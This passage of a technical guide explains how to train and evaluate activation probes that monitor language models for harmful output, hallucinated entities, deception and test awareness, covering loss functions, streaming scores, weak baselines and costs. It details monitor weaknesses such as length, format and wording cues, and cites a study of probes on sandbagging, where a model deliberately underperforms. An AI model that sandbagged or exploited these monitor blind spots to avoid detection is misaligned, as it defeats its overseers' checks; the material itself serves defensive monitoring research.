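3. Compute the usual logistic loss, loss_t, for each window, with p_t = sigmoid(z̄_t)
4. Give each window a weight: a_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / (sum of e^(z̄/τ) over all windows), with τ = 1
5. Add up the weighted losses: loss = Σ a_t × loss_t

The first window ends at the 16th token. A text with fewer than 16 tokens gets a single prediction from the average of all its logits.

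The averaging in step 2 prevents one odd token from causing an alarm. If a token scores +10 and its 15 neighbours each score −3, the window's logit is (10 − 45) / 16 = −2.2, which is still a clear "no".

The weights in step 4 solve the problem of the shared beginning. Suppose answer A is labeled harmful, answer B is labeled harmless, and each has 200 windows, the first 100 of which are the same. The probe gives these shared windows a logit of −3 and the harmful second half of A a logit of +3. Each window in that half has e⁶ ≈ 403 times the weight of a window in the beginning, so the beginning has only 0.25% of A's total weight. In B, every window scores −3, so the beginning has 50%. The harmless label therefore counts about 200 times as much as the harmful one for the shared windows, and the best p for the beginning falls from 0.5 to about 0.005.

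The next table compares the loss under equal weights and under softmax weights. In the last row, the probe wrongly assigns a logit of +3 to 20 of the 200 windows in a harmless answer.

| Answer | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first half harmless | 1.55 | 0.06 |
| Harmless, all windows at −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Harmless, 20 windows at +3 | 0.35 | 2.98 |

With equal weights, the loss is large for the harmful answer even though the probe classifies every window correctly. With softmax weights, the loss is large only for the false alarm. Softmax weights therefore suit a detector that stops the model at the first alarm, because a single false alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

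The protection is weaker when the beginning is very long. If 10,000 harmless windows with logits of −3 came before ten harmful ones with logits of +3, the beginning would get 71% of the weight, which is the same dilution problem in the training loss. If the logits were −6 and +6, the beginning's share would be below 1%.

McKenzie and colleagues' softmax probe uses similar weights to pool scores, then computes a single loss from the result. Training therefore tests only the score of the finished text, and a high-scoring passage can make up for low scores elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues apply the weights to losses instead, so each window's score is trained as a separate prediction. A detector needs this to score text while the model is writing it.

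### How much the new loss helps

Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people's exchanges were in the training data. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and counted an attack as successful if the answer was harmful and the probe never flagged it. Each change lowered the attack success rate, and both together lowered it most. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer ones did worse.

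Another loss uses the highest probability reached so far as the prediction at each token. This resembles real use, since an alarm can't be taken back once the model has stopped. But only the highest-scoring position affects the update, which can make training difficult. A variant starts with ordinary per-token probabilities and gradually shifts to the highest so far. Both performed worse than the softmax-weighted loss.

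Ant Group's researchers repeated part of the comparison on their own model, Ling-3.0-flash, using the same training data and probe design for every loss. For the response AUROC in the table, each answer's score is its highest token score. The token AUROC measures how often tokens from the point where harm begins score higher than harmless ones. Both are averages over three test sets.

| Training loss | Response AUROC | Token AUROC |
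|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Softmax weights, after Cunningham and colleagues | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Kelp, from Alibaba | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe | 0.989 | 0.948 |

Softmax weights improved both the ranking of whole answers and the ability to locate harm within them. Kelp ranked whole answers best but was the worst at locating the harm, so a builder who needs to stop harmful answers in time should measure both.

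Softmax weights may add noise at the start of training, when the logits are almost random and a token that scores high by accident gets a large weight. SingProbe's own loss therefore starts with nearly equal weights and moves towards softmax weights as the predictions spread out. The reasoning is plausible, but the token AUROC rose by only 0.0003.

He et al. compared the softmax-weighted loss with methods that pool scores. The table gives mean log-space AUROC on their seven tests with chemical-weapons requests, with their own method in the last column.

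| Model | Softmax pooling | Rolling attention | Softmax-weighted loss | Top eight windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The softmax-weighted loss does clearly better than both pooling methods here, although its 16-token windows may account for part of the lead. On the much shorter high-stakes conversations, it was one to three points behind softmax pooling on all three models. It may offer no benefit to builders who work with short texts and don't need scores while the text is being written.

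He et al. argue that softmax weights still let a few high-scoring windows dominate. Their method averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows and computes one loss from that average. For harmless texts, it adds a penalty when the scores of suspicious windows vary widely. The method improves on the softmax-weighted loss by two to three points, but on Llama the results varied by about as much between training runs.

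They describe the top-eight rule as requiring evidence from several places, but neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. Eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens, and one very high-scoring token can raise the scores of all eight. Picking windows that don't overlap would enforce the requirement more strictly.

### Reading every layer

Cunningham and colleagues' probe also reads all L layers of the model. It joins each token's activations from these layers into one vector, so w has L × d weights. For a model with 32 layers and d = 4,096, that is 131,072 weights instead of 4,096. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read all layers, and every version that read fewer layers did worse.

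The benefit was smaller in Ant Group's tests, which used the same probe design with one, two, three, five or eight layers. Going from one layer to three raised the AUROC for detecting harmful answers during generation from 0.977 to 0.982, and for detecting made-up facts from 0.775 to 0.796. Eight layers raised the made-up facts score only to 0.799, and Ant Group's lab chose three.

The two results are compatible. Raising AUROC from 0.977 to 0.982 removes about a quarter of the remaining ranking errors, and AUROC is a poor guide to detection at a 0.1% false positive rate. The attackers in Anthropic's data were also trying to avoid detection, which may make signals from many layers more useful. Three layers spread through the model are a sensible start, but a builder who faces determined attackers should test using every layer.

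Reading all layers makes the training data harder to store. Activations for 10,000 texts of 1,000 tokens take up 82 gigabytes for one layer and 2.6 terabytes for 32 layers. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to rerun the language model during training than to save and reload its activations, and they trained several probes at once on each batch. Kramár and colleagues, who read one layer, recommend saving the activations to disk.

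A probe's performance also depends on which activations it reads. He and colleagues tried reading each block's output by itself, before the model adds it to the running total that probes usually read. On chemical weapons, the feed-forward blocks' outputs raised log-space AUROC by 7 to 12 points over the running total. On biological weapons, the best choice raised it by only 1.5 to 3.6 points, and for two of the three models that choice was the attention blocks' output. These gains are as large as those from changing the loss, and testing the alternatives requires no new labels.

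### Labelling the harmful tokens

A builder could avoid the shared-beginning problem by labelling individual tokens, but would have difficulty deciding which tokens are harmful and paying for the labels.

A LessWrong post, *Try training token-level probes*, describes a small experiment with false statements. Claude wrote about 500 questions, each with a right answer and a wrong one, such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London." A smaller Claude model then marked the words that made the wrong answers false. It processed roughly 150 answers, but skipped tokens in about 10% of them and marked nothing as false in about 30%, which left about 100 usable answers.

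The post compares four logistic-regression probes on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The probe trained on the mean activation and the one trained on the last token did about equally well. The probe trained with the answer's label copied to every token did badly, as expected from the bleach example. The fourth, trained on the token labels, usually gave high scores to the words that were wrong and low scores to the rest. It was also better than the mean probe at classifying whole statements, although it was trained on 114 statements and the mean probe on more than 600.

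The result suggests that one token label can be as useful for training as several whole-text labels, but the evidence is weak. The two probes were tested on different statements, the penalty on large weights was chosen using the test set, and the probe did not transfer well to statements in another format. Some tokens also can't be judged when they appear. In "The human heart has two chambers", "two" can't be judged wrong until "chambers" appears.

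Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used token labels on a much larger scale in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They looked for made-up names, dates, places and citations, which have clear boundaries and can be checked. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each item in a model's long answers and labelled it as supported or not. The main probes trained on about 25,000 answers from five models.

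These labels are far from perfect. A person who checked 50 items agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Claude found 81% of the errors deliberately inserted into texts and wrongly rejected 16% of the unchanged items.

A label for an item can also be too broad. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

loss = (1 − ω) × (weighted sum of the token losses) + ω × (sum of one loss per item, based on its highest token probability)

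Training starts at ω = 0, where every token in the item has to match the label, and ends at ω = 1, where one high-scoring token is enough to identify a made-up item.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues' linear probe had an AUROC of 0.867 and found 65% of the made-up items at a 10% false positive rate. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, had an AUROC of 0.714 and found 39%. The probe is much better, but its false positive rate applies to each item, so it would wrongly flag about three items in an answer with 30 correct names and dates. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production. They didn't train a probe on whole-answer labels for comparison, so their results don't show how much the token labels added.

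The labels can at least be reused for another model. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own. Short trivia answers are much easier to label, but probes trained only on those had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers.

For harmful content, it is less clear which words to label. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) tried three methods. One marked the tokens to which a safety-trained model and an uncensored one gave very different probabilities. Another had GPT-4o-mini delete words until the text was harmless. The third, which worked best, marked all the nouns, verbs and other content words in harmful sentences. Ant Group's researchers inspected the resulting dataset and found many wrong labels, because whether a word is harmful usually depends on the words around it.

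An easier option is to find the point where harm begins, then label every token before it 0 and every token after it 1. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) used an existing guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, to find this point in answers already labelled unsafe, and the model found it in 88.4% of them. Qwen3Guard-Stream's own training labels took more work. Its developers generated several continuations from each token and counted how many were unsafe, according to the *SingProbe Technical Report*. At four continuations per token, a 500-token answer would need 2,000 continuations.

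It isn't clear that these labels lead to better detectors. In Ant Group's tests, SingProbe, trained with only whole-answer labels, had a token AUROC of 0.948, while the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream had 0.899. In tests by Zibakhsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-Stream did better, catching 84.7% of harmful answers at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 83.6% for their own detector and 71.8% for SingProbe. But they ran SingProbe on a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters, whose activations may hold less information, and used a test set from Qwen3Guard's developers. Their own detector also runs each token through the upper half of the language model a second time, with small trained additions to the frozen weights, so its lead over SingProbe can't be credited to the labels alone.

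The choice of texts may matter as much as the labels. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that in most collections, nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token. A detector can then do well by judging the user's request and ignoring the answer. A probe on the answer's tokens can make the same mistake, because the activations at those tokens also reflect the request. To prevent this, the training and test data should include polite refusals of harmful requests, and harmless beginnings that lead to both harmless and harmful endings.

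A reasonable plan is to start with whole-text labels and the softmax-weighted loss. Token labels are most worth collecting when the property occurs at a specific place in the text and someone can check it, as with an invented citation.

### Updating the score at each new token

An exponential moving average (EMA) of token scores lets a live detector avoid rereading the whole text whenever the model adds a token. Each new value depends only on the previous value and the new token's score. Cunningham and colleagues train with 16-token windows but use an EMA in production for this reason. An EMA stores one number, whereas a window has to store the latest 16 scores.

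An attention probe looks harder to update, since every new token changes the weights of all the others. Recomputing the average each time would take 1 + 2 + … + n steps, or about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues show that this is unnecessary. For each head, the output after n tokens is a fraction:

A_n = N_n / D_n

N_n = e^(ℓ₁)s₁ + … + e^(ℓ_n)s_n

D_n = e^(ℓ₁) + … + e^(ℓ_n)

As before, ℓ_j is the query logit of token j and s_j its score. The query vector is fixed, so a new token never changes ℓ_j or s_j for earlier tokens. It only adds one term to the numerator and one to the denominator:

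N_(n+1) = N_n + e^(ℓ_(n+1)) s_(n+1)

D_(n+1) = D_n + e^(ℓ_(n+1))

The program can discard the activation after adding these terms. Each head needs two stored numbers regardless of text length, and total computation grows linearly with length. The table shows the calculation for three tokens, with an EMA at α = 0.5 for comparison.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query logit ℓ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
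| Score s | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| e^ℓ | 1 | 7.39 | 1 |
| Numerator N | −1 | −1 + 29.56 = 28.56 | 28.56 − 1 = 27.56 |
| Denominator D | 1 | 8.39 | 9.39 |
| Attention output N / D | −1 | 3.40 | 2.93 |
| EMA | −0.5 | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| Highest score so far | −1 | 4 | 4 |

With very large query logits, e^ℓ can exceed what the computer can store. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens at a logit of about 89. Kramár and colleagues therefore store the output A and the logarithm of D, and update the output as

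A_(n+1) = A_n + β × (s_(n+1) − A_n), where β = e^(ℓ_(n+1)) / D_(n+1)

For the third token, β = 1 / 9.39 = 0.107, and the output is 3.40 + 0.107 × (−1 − 3.40) = 2.93, as before.

The shortcut fails for probes with self-attention, which must keep information about every earlier token to compare it with each new one.

### Alarms that fade and alarms that last

In the example, the attention output and the EMA fall after the second token, while the highest score stays at 4. The next table lists how many numbers each rule stores for windows of T tokens, and whether its score can fall after rising.

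| Rule | Stored numbers | Can the score fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | yes |
| EMA | 1 | yes |
| Attention | 2 per head | yes |
| Mean of the latest T scores | T | yes |
| Highest EMA or highest window mean so far | one more than without the maximum | no |
| MultiMax | 1 per head | no |
| Rolling attention | 2T + 1 per head | no |

Earlier scores fade much faster from the EMA than from the attention output. If every token after the third also has a query logit of 0 and a score of −1, the EMA is below zero at the fourth token, while the attention output stays above zero until the 31st.

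An attention probe also becomes slower to flag harmful text as an answer gets longer, because the factor β shrinks as the denominator grows. After 10,000 tokens with query logits of 0, a harmful token with a query logit of 5 moves the output only 1.5% of the way to that token's score. An EMA always moves by the same fraction, so it is the better choice for long answers.

If the system stops the model at the first alarm, a later fall in the score makes no difference, so checking a fading score at every token has the same effect as taking its highest value over the whole text. The builder should therefore set the threshold using harmless answers of realistic length, taking the highest score from each. Zibakhsh and colleagues did this with 1,703 safe answers. Fading matters more when the system only alerts a person or calls a second classifier, because the current score then shows whether the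 problem is still going on.

Smoothing delays the alarm. If the scores jump from −3 to +3 when the harm begins, a 16-token average rises above zero at the ninth harmful token, and an EMA with α = 0.1 at the seventh. By then the user may have seen a few words of the harmful passage, unless the system holds back the latest tokens. In Zibakhsh and colleagues' tests, the median delay was 5 to 7 tokens at a 5% false positive rate. At 1%, it rose to about 8 tokens for their detector, 12 for SingProbe and 17 for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

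## Checking that the gain is real

A complicated probe can beat a simple one for reasons other than its design. The simple probe may have been poorly trained, or the complicated one may have had a lucky random start. The test texts' labels may also be predictable from length or formatting, and some pooling rules pick up such cues more than others.

### Weak baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, describe a gain that mostly disappeared when they improved the baseline. They compared probes on ordinary activations with probes on features from a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

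Most of their probes read only the last token. For a multi-token test on 60 randomly chosen datasets, they took each feature's highest value in the text and trained a probe on 128 of the features. They later added an attention probe on ordinary activations. To compare feature probes with activation probes, they then used validation data to choose between the last-token and multi-token versions of each.

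| Probe on autoencoder features | Probe on ordinary activations | Datasets won by the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Last token or attention, whichever did better on validation data | 8.7% |

The autoencoder lost more than half of its wins once the baseline could also read the whole text. The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets rather than whole numbers out of 60, so the result depends on a handful of datasets.

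An earlier Anthropic study that favoured autoencoders used a poor multi-token baseline, which took the maximum of each activation dimension separately across tokens. Taking the maximum works for autoencoder features because they are zero unless their concept is present, but a single activation dimension mixes many concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline performed badly.

Even a sensible baseline can perform poorly if its training settings don't suit it. On public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' mean-pooled linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression reached about 0.94 to 0.95 in results they took from Kantamneni and colleagues. The two were about equal on news topics, but on virtue ethics the linear probe scored 0.67 and logistic regression 0.99.

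Kramár and colleagues blame their training setup, which they had tuned for probes with at least ten or a hundred times as many parameters. Based on the listed settings, the penalty on large weights may have been too weak. Over 1,000 steps, it would shrink the random starting weights by only about 0.03%, so the finished probe keeps much of its random starting values wherever the training texts don't determine the weights. Pooling may also have contributed, because the logistic regression probably read the last token, as in most of Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments.

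The attention probe's lead in median AUROC would have been 0.17 instead of 0.03 if the baseline had been the badly trained probe. Kramár and colleagues used logistic regression in their main charts for this reason, but in an appendix they still use the badly trained probe to argue that the choice of design matters about ten times as much as the random initialization.

EleutherAI found a similar problem with optimisers, the procedures that adjust a probe's weights during training. Mean probes did better with LBFGS than with AdamW, the usual choice for large networks. LBFGS uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves, and it suits small, smooth problems. An eight-head attention probe trained with AdamW beat every mean probe trained with AdamW, but only most of those trained with LBFGS. Training both designs with the same optimiser, AdamW, would therefore have exaggerated the attention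 probe's gain.

Undertraining is easy to detect in a linear probe. With a penalty on the squared weights, the loss has a single minimum, so any two optimisers should reach the same value. If one reaches a clearly lower loss, the other hasn't converged.

Settings also don't carry over from one language model to another. Sadeghi and Becker found that activations within a class had an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A probe on LLaMA therefore needs weights roughly 600 to 800 times as large as one on Gemma to produce logits of the same size, so the same penalty restrains it far more. Rescaling each dimension to a standard deviation of 1, using only the training data, removes most of this difference. The builder still has to tune each kind of probe separately, as McKenzie and colleagues did.

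### Lucky runs and small test sets

A probe's seed is the number that determines its random starting weights. The table shows how choosing the best of 100 seeds on validation data changed the test loss of five of Kramár and colleagues' designs. Test loss is their weighted test error written as a fraction. The last column is for the seed that did best on the test data, which a builder could not have known in advance.

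| Design | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| MultiMax | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Linear, mean | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

Across all designs, choosing the seed lowered test loss by a median of 0.003 and an average of 0.008. Kramár and colleagues report that the best design beat the mean-pooled linear probe by 0.039, which is 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. They therefore recommend working on the design before the seed.

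The paper describes the 0.039 as a difference between median seeds, but it subtracts the best design's chosen seed (0.025) from the linear probe's median seed (0.064). Comparing the two medians gives 0.037, so the conclusion still holds. More seriously, the paper lists only one set of training settings. If the linear probe was undertrained here too, that explains part of the gap.

The 13-to-1 ratio also applies only to a comparison with a weak design. Rolling attention beats ordinary attention by 0.011 at the median seed, but ordinary attention itself improves by 0.020 between its median seed (0.038) and its best (0.018). Someone who trained each design once could easily rank them wrongly. Someone who picked each design's best seed by test score would rank them wrongly, because ordinary attention's best run beats rolling attention's.

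Kantamneni and Engels nearly made this mistake themselves. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that autoencoder probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when they compared the highest test scores. When they instead chose methods by validation score, they could no longer reliably pick the better one, and they concluded that the wins were probably due to chance.

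Both designs should also get the same number of runs. If ten runs of one design differ only by normally distributed noise, the best will on average be 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical run. The best of ten runs of a new design would therefore appear to beat a single run of an identical old one.

Training with several seeds doesn't help if the test set is too small. Suppose an old probe catches 150 of 200 harmful texts and a new one catches 158, a gain of four percentage points. Only the texts that one probe catches and the other misses are evidence about which is better. Suppose there are 20 of these, 14 caught by the new probe and 6 by the old one. Two equally good probes would split 20 such texts at least this unevenly about 12% of the time.

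The usual way to check a gain in AUROC is a paired bootstrap. The builder draws a random sample of the test texts, with repeats allowed, computes the AUROC of both probes on that sample and records the difference. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference depends on the particular texts. The bootstrap doesn't measure variation between training runs, so the builder still needs to train with several seeds.

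Wrong labels also make small gains hard to trust. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a widely used grammar dataset labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. They had three language models classify 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority answer differed from the dataset's label in 25% of cases. On such data, a gain of one or two points may only mean that a probe has learned the labellers' mistakes, so the texts on which two probes disagree are worth reading.

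### How a pooled score can reveal length and endings

A mean-pooled probe can measure the length of a text even though averaging seems to remove it. The first token's activation often differs greatly from the others. If it is x₁ and the remaining activations average m, the mean over n tokens is

x̄ = m + (x₁ − m) / n

The last term shrinks as the text grows. If the first token scores 300 along some direction and every other token scores 0, the mean is 3 for 100 tokens and 0.3 for 1,000. When harmful training texts are mostly longer than harmless ones, a probe can use this direction to separate them by length. Leaving the opening marker out of the average removes the easiest length cue for the probe to use. Rules that take the highest score also reveal length, since the highest score is usually higher when there are more tokens.

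Text length can be a very strong cue. Kantamneni and colleagues found one autoencoder feature that separated news categories with AUROCs of 0.988 to 0.991 on three tasks, apparently by responding to length rather than subject. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple measures of answer length often matched or beat more sophisticated hallucination detectors, including semantic entropy.

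The way a text ends can also reveal its label. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A single feature that responded mostly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. The researchers also ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found, by looking at the highest-scoring tokens, that it had learned the same cue.

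How much a text's ending affects the probe's score depends on the pooling rule. Suppose all the harmful training texts close with the same five-token phrase, and each of those tokens scores three points higher than the rest. The phrase raises both the last-token score and the highest token score by 3, but it raises the mean by only 0.3 in a text of 50 tokens and 0.015 in one of 1,000. Averaging does not dilute cues that run through the whole text, such as a formal style or rigid layout. A test set that changes only the endings will therefore favour averaging, and one that changes the overall format may favour the last-token score.

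A builder can remove length as a cue by matching the two classes on length. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for a probe meant to distinguish test questions from ordinary requests. Before matching, the median length was 248 characters for the test questions and 113 for the requests. She sorted the questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of requests from each range, which left 1,076 texts per class.

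Another check is to report results separately for each range of text lengths. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every length quartile but 0.865 for the longest tenth, which contained only 31 texts.

Comparing naturally short texts with naturally long ones is less informative than padding the same texts with irrelevant material, because natural texts differ in more than length. Fujikawa and Sato found that max pooling's lead over averaging on one model grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points when they raised the limit on answers from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but they warn that the prompts and the share of wrong answers also changed.

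### Templates, and an experiment on which tokens to average

Matching lengths did not make Devbunova's probe reliable. She trained it to tell standard benchmark questions from everyday requests, using Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token. She then rewrote everyday requests in the benchmarks' rigid format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often two versions of the probe classified a text as a test.

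| Texts | Trained on two kinds of text | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Everyday requests | 0% | 0% |
| Everyday requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Test prompts in conversational form | 0% | 100% |

The first version of the probe had learned to recognise the format. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without the rigid layout had almost no effect. Training on all four kinds of text fixed the errors, but this doesn't prove that the probe learned what a test is. The final test texts came from the same four sources as the training texts, so the probe could have learned to recognise each source instead.

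In these tests the probe always read the last token. A 2026 experiment on deception probes tested whether a template's effect depends on the pooling rule. It trained the probes on role-played dialogues with honest or deceptive characters, then tested them on sandbagging, where a model deliberately gives worse answers than it could. In earlier tests on five models, probes that averaged over the whole response had AUROCs of only 0.16 to 0.27, so they mostly ranked deceptive responses below honest ones. The researcher suspected that this was due to a difference in format, since the training responses were free dialogue and the test responses were structured answers to multiple-choice questions.

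After exploring two models, the researcher chose to compare the whole response with its last four tokens, and froze the main measurement and the rest of the design before the final test on Llama-3.2-3B. For each pooling rule, they trained a separate probe on 287 role-played examples and tested it on 912 sandbagging examples, first with the original responses and then with a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer.

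| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% bootstrap interval 0.350 to 0.448), or 0.395 after a later correction to the training texts. The last four tokens look like the better choice on the original responses, but the whole response looks better on the fixed sentences. A builder who tested only one format would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who tested only the other, although neither probe is usable.

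Because the researcher chose the four-token window in advance, the result can't come from trying many windows on the final model and reporting the most striking one. But the fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning, so formatting may not be the whole cause. The final test also covered only one model. The test data had a problem too, because a score based only on which dataset a question came from predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.946.

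Small choices about which tokens to average can matter even when researchers use the same pooling rule. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, recreated a published method for measuring whether models recognise tests. The description didn't specify several details, including whether to average over blank tokens and the opening marker, and which layers to consider. Noël ran 12 versions that fitted the description. The choice of version explained 27.5% of the variation in the scores, about ten times as much as the differences between the models the method was meant to compare. A paper that reports only "mean pooling" therefore doesn't give enough detail to reproduce its result.

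### Baselines that never see an activation

If a classifier that counts words does as well as a probe, the test can't show that the probe detects more than word choice. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared last-token probes for malicious prompts with a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases. On familiar data, the probes were more than 98% accurate and the word counter was mostly above 95%. The probes failed on data from new sources. One on Gemma-3-27B fell from 99.4% on familiar data to 0% on the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

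Wang and colleagues also replaced the harmful parts of prompts and kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these texts as harmless. After a language model rephrased the texts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% on the two datasets tested. The probes had apparently learned the wording of malicious prompts in the training data. Wang and colleagues did not test pooled probes, so a builder has to run the same check to find out whether pooling helps.

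In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a word counter on seven public benchmarks for detecting rule violations. The word counter did so well on four of them that those benchmarks could not show whether a detector understood the rules. On one, its AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.784 for the researchers' probe.

Random directions, chosen with the same search budget as the probe's, reached 0.714 on the benchmark where the probe reached 0.952. A search over layers and settings can therefore score well above 0.5 by chance, so the winner is best compared with what the same search achieves with random directions.

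Good ranking on new data doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. When Sadhu and colleagues trained on several datasets and tested on one they had left out, mean AUROC was 0.728. But with a threshold carried over from other domains, the false positive rate at their target of 95% detection rose to between 77% and 94%.

### A protocol for comparing probes

The steps below are for comparing a simple detector with a proposed multi-token one. It is best to write down the choices in advance and not use the final test set until they are fixed.

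1. Divide the data into four parts, for training, choosing layers and settings, setting thresholds, and the final test. Keep texts that share a template or an underlying request in the same part, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) does by holding out whole problems. The risk is real: Kramár and colleagues found that 1,711 of their 2,147 candidate long attacks reused requests from the short training data, and they excluded them.
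2. Train linear probes on the last word, the last template token and the mean of all tokens. Score the mean-trained probe with a rolling mean and an exponential moving average as well. Tune the penalty for each, and check with a second optimiser that training has finished. Add an ordinary attention probe if the proposed design is more complicated than that.
3. Give the proposed design the same number of settings to try as its competitors. Train every design that can get stuck in a local minimum with at least five seeds, choose one on validation data, and report the median and the spread alongside it.
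4. Set each design's threshold on separate harmless texts, at the false positive rate the operator can accept. Report the false positive rate that this threshold produces on the test set, together with the detection rate.
5. Test on sources that contributed nothing to training or to the thresholds. Kramár and colleagues, for example, used only non-coding prompts as ordinary traffic for validation and only coding prompts for testing. Include texts much longer than the training texts, made by padding both harmful and harmless examples with the same kind of material, and change the format and closing words without changing the labels.
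6. Run classifiers that see only word counts, only the length or only the source of each text. If one of them comes close to the probes, rebuild the test set before comparing designs on it.
7. Compare the proposed design with the best simple probe on the same texts, using a paired bootstrap or a count of the texts on which they disagree. Keep the larger probe only if its lead holds on the new sources, at the operator's threshold and for most seeds.

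## Counting the cost and choosing a probe

A more complicated probe can pass all of these checks and still gain too little to justify the extra resources it needs. A detector needs labelled texts, storage, training and computation on live traffic. It also needs repeated work whenever the language model changes, and it may delay responses to users. Reading many tokens instead of one adds to only some of these burdens, and it hardly affects computation on live traffic, the one people quote most often.

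### People's time

Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the 1,928 short attacks that Kramár and colleagues used for training. At three minutes per text, that would be 96 hours of skilled work.

Anthropic used models for much of this work. For their 2026 probe, Cunningham and colleagues took the labels from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, which gave each exchange a probability of being harmful. The yes-or-no labels from their synthetic data worked about as well. They trained the probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges, and adding more did not improve it.

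People still spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing Anthropic's finished system by attacking it, for rewards of up to $35,000. The amount of human work doesn't depend on how many tokens the probe reads, unless the builder wants a label for every token.

### Storing activations or computing them again

With d = 4,096 and 16-bit numbers, one activation takes 8,192 bytes. The table shows what you have to store for different probes, given 10,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each.

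| Probe | Vectors kept per text | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 1 | 82 MB |
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 1 | 82 MB |
| Linear, separate averages of every 16 tokens | 63 | 5.2 GB |
| Attention, or a network before pooling | 1,000 | 82 GB |
| Linear, every token in all 32 layers | 32,000 | 2.6 TB |

Storage grows a thousandfold only when the probe has to learn from the tokens separately.

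The alternative to storing activations is to rerun the language model during training. Suppose a processor does 200 trillion operations per second and a disk delivers 2 gigabytes per second. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, so one pass over these ten million tokens takes 13 minutes. Reading the stored activations takes 41 seconds for one layer and 22 minutes for all 32. Storing is therefore faster for one layer, but recomputing is faster for all 32. This fits with Google DeepMind and Anthropic giving opposite advice.

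Compute time also depends on the number of passes over the data. Kramár and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes. Recomputing the activations every time, at 13 minutes per pass, would take nine days.

Training a probe usually takes little computation. With 1,000 passes over stored averages, a linear probe trains in seconds on a laptop. A two-layer network of width 100 that reads every token needs about 100,000 times as many operations, or roughly two minutes on the same hypothetical processor. Training it from 100 random starts takes three and a half hours, and trying more layers or penalty settings multiplies that time. But texts of a million tokens made Kramár and colleagues' training take 22 times as much computation.

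### Running the probe

In the next table, each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation, so a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers takes about 8,192 operations. An attention head computes two such sums per token, one for its query and one for its value, as in the code that accompanies EleutherAI's *attention probes*.

| Detector | Calculation | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2 × 4,096 | 8,192 |
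| Eight attention heads | 16 × 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Two-layer network of width 100, then ten heads | 2 × (409,600 + 10,000 + 2,000) | 843,200 |
| Language model with 4 billion parameters | 2 × 4 billion | 8 billion |

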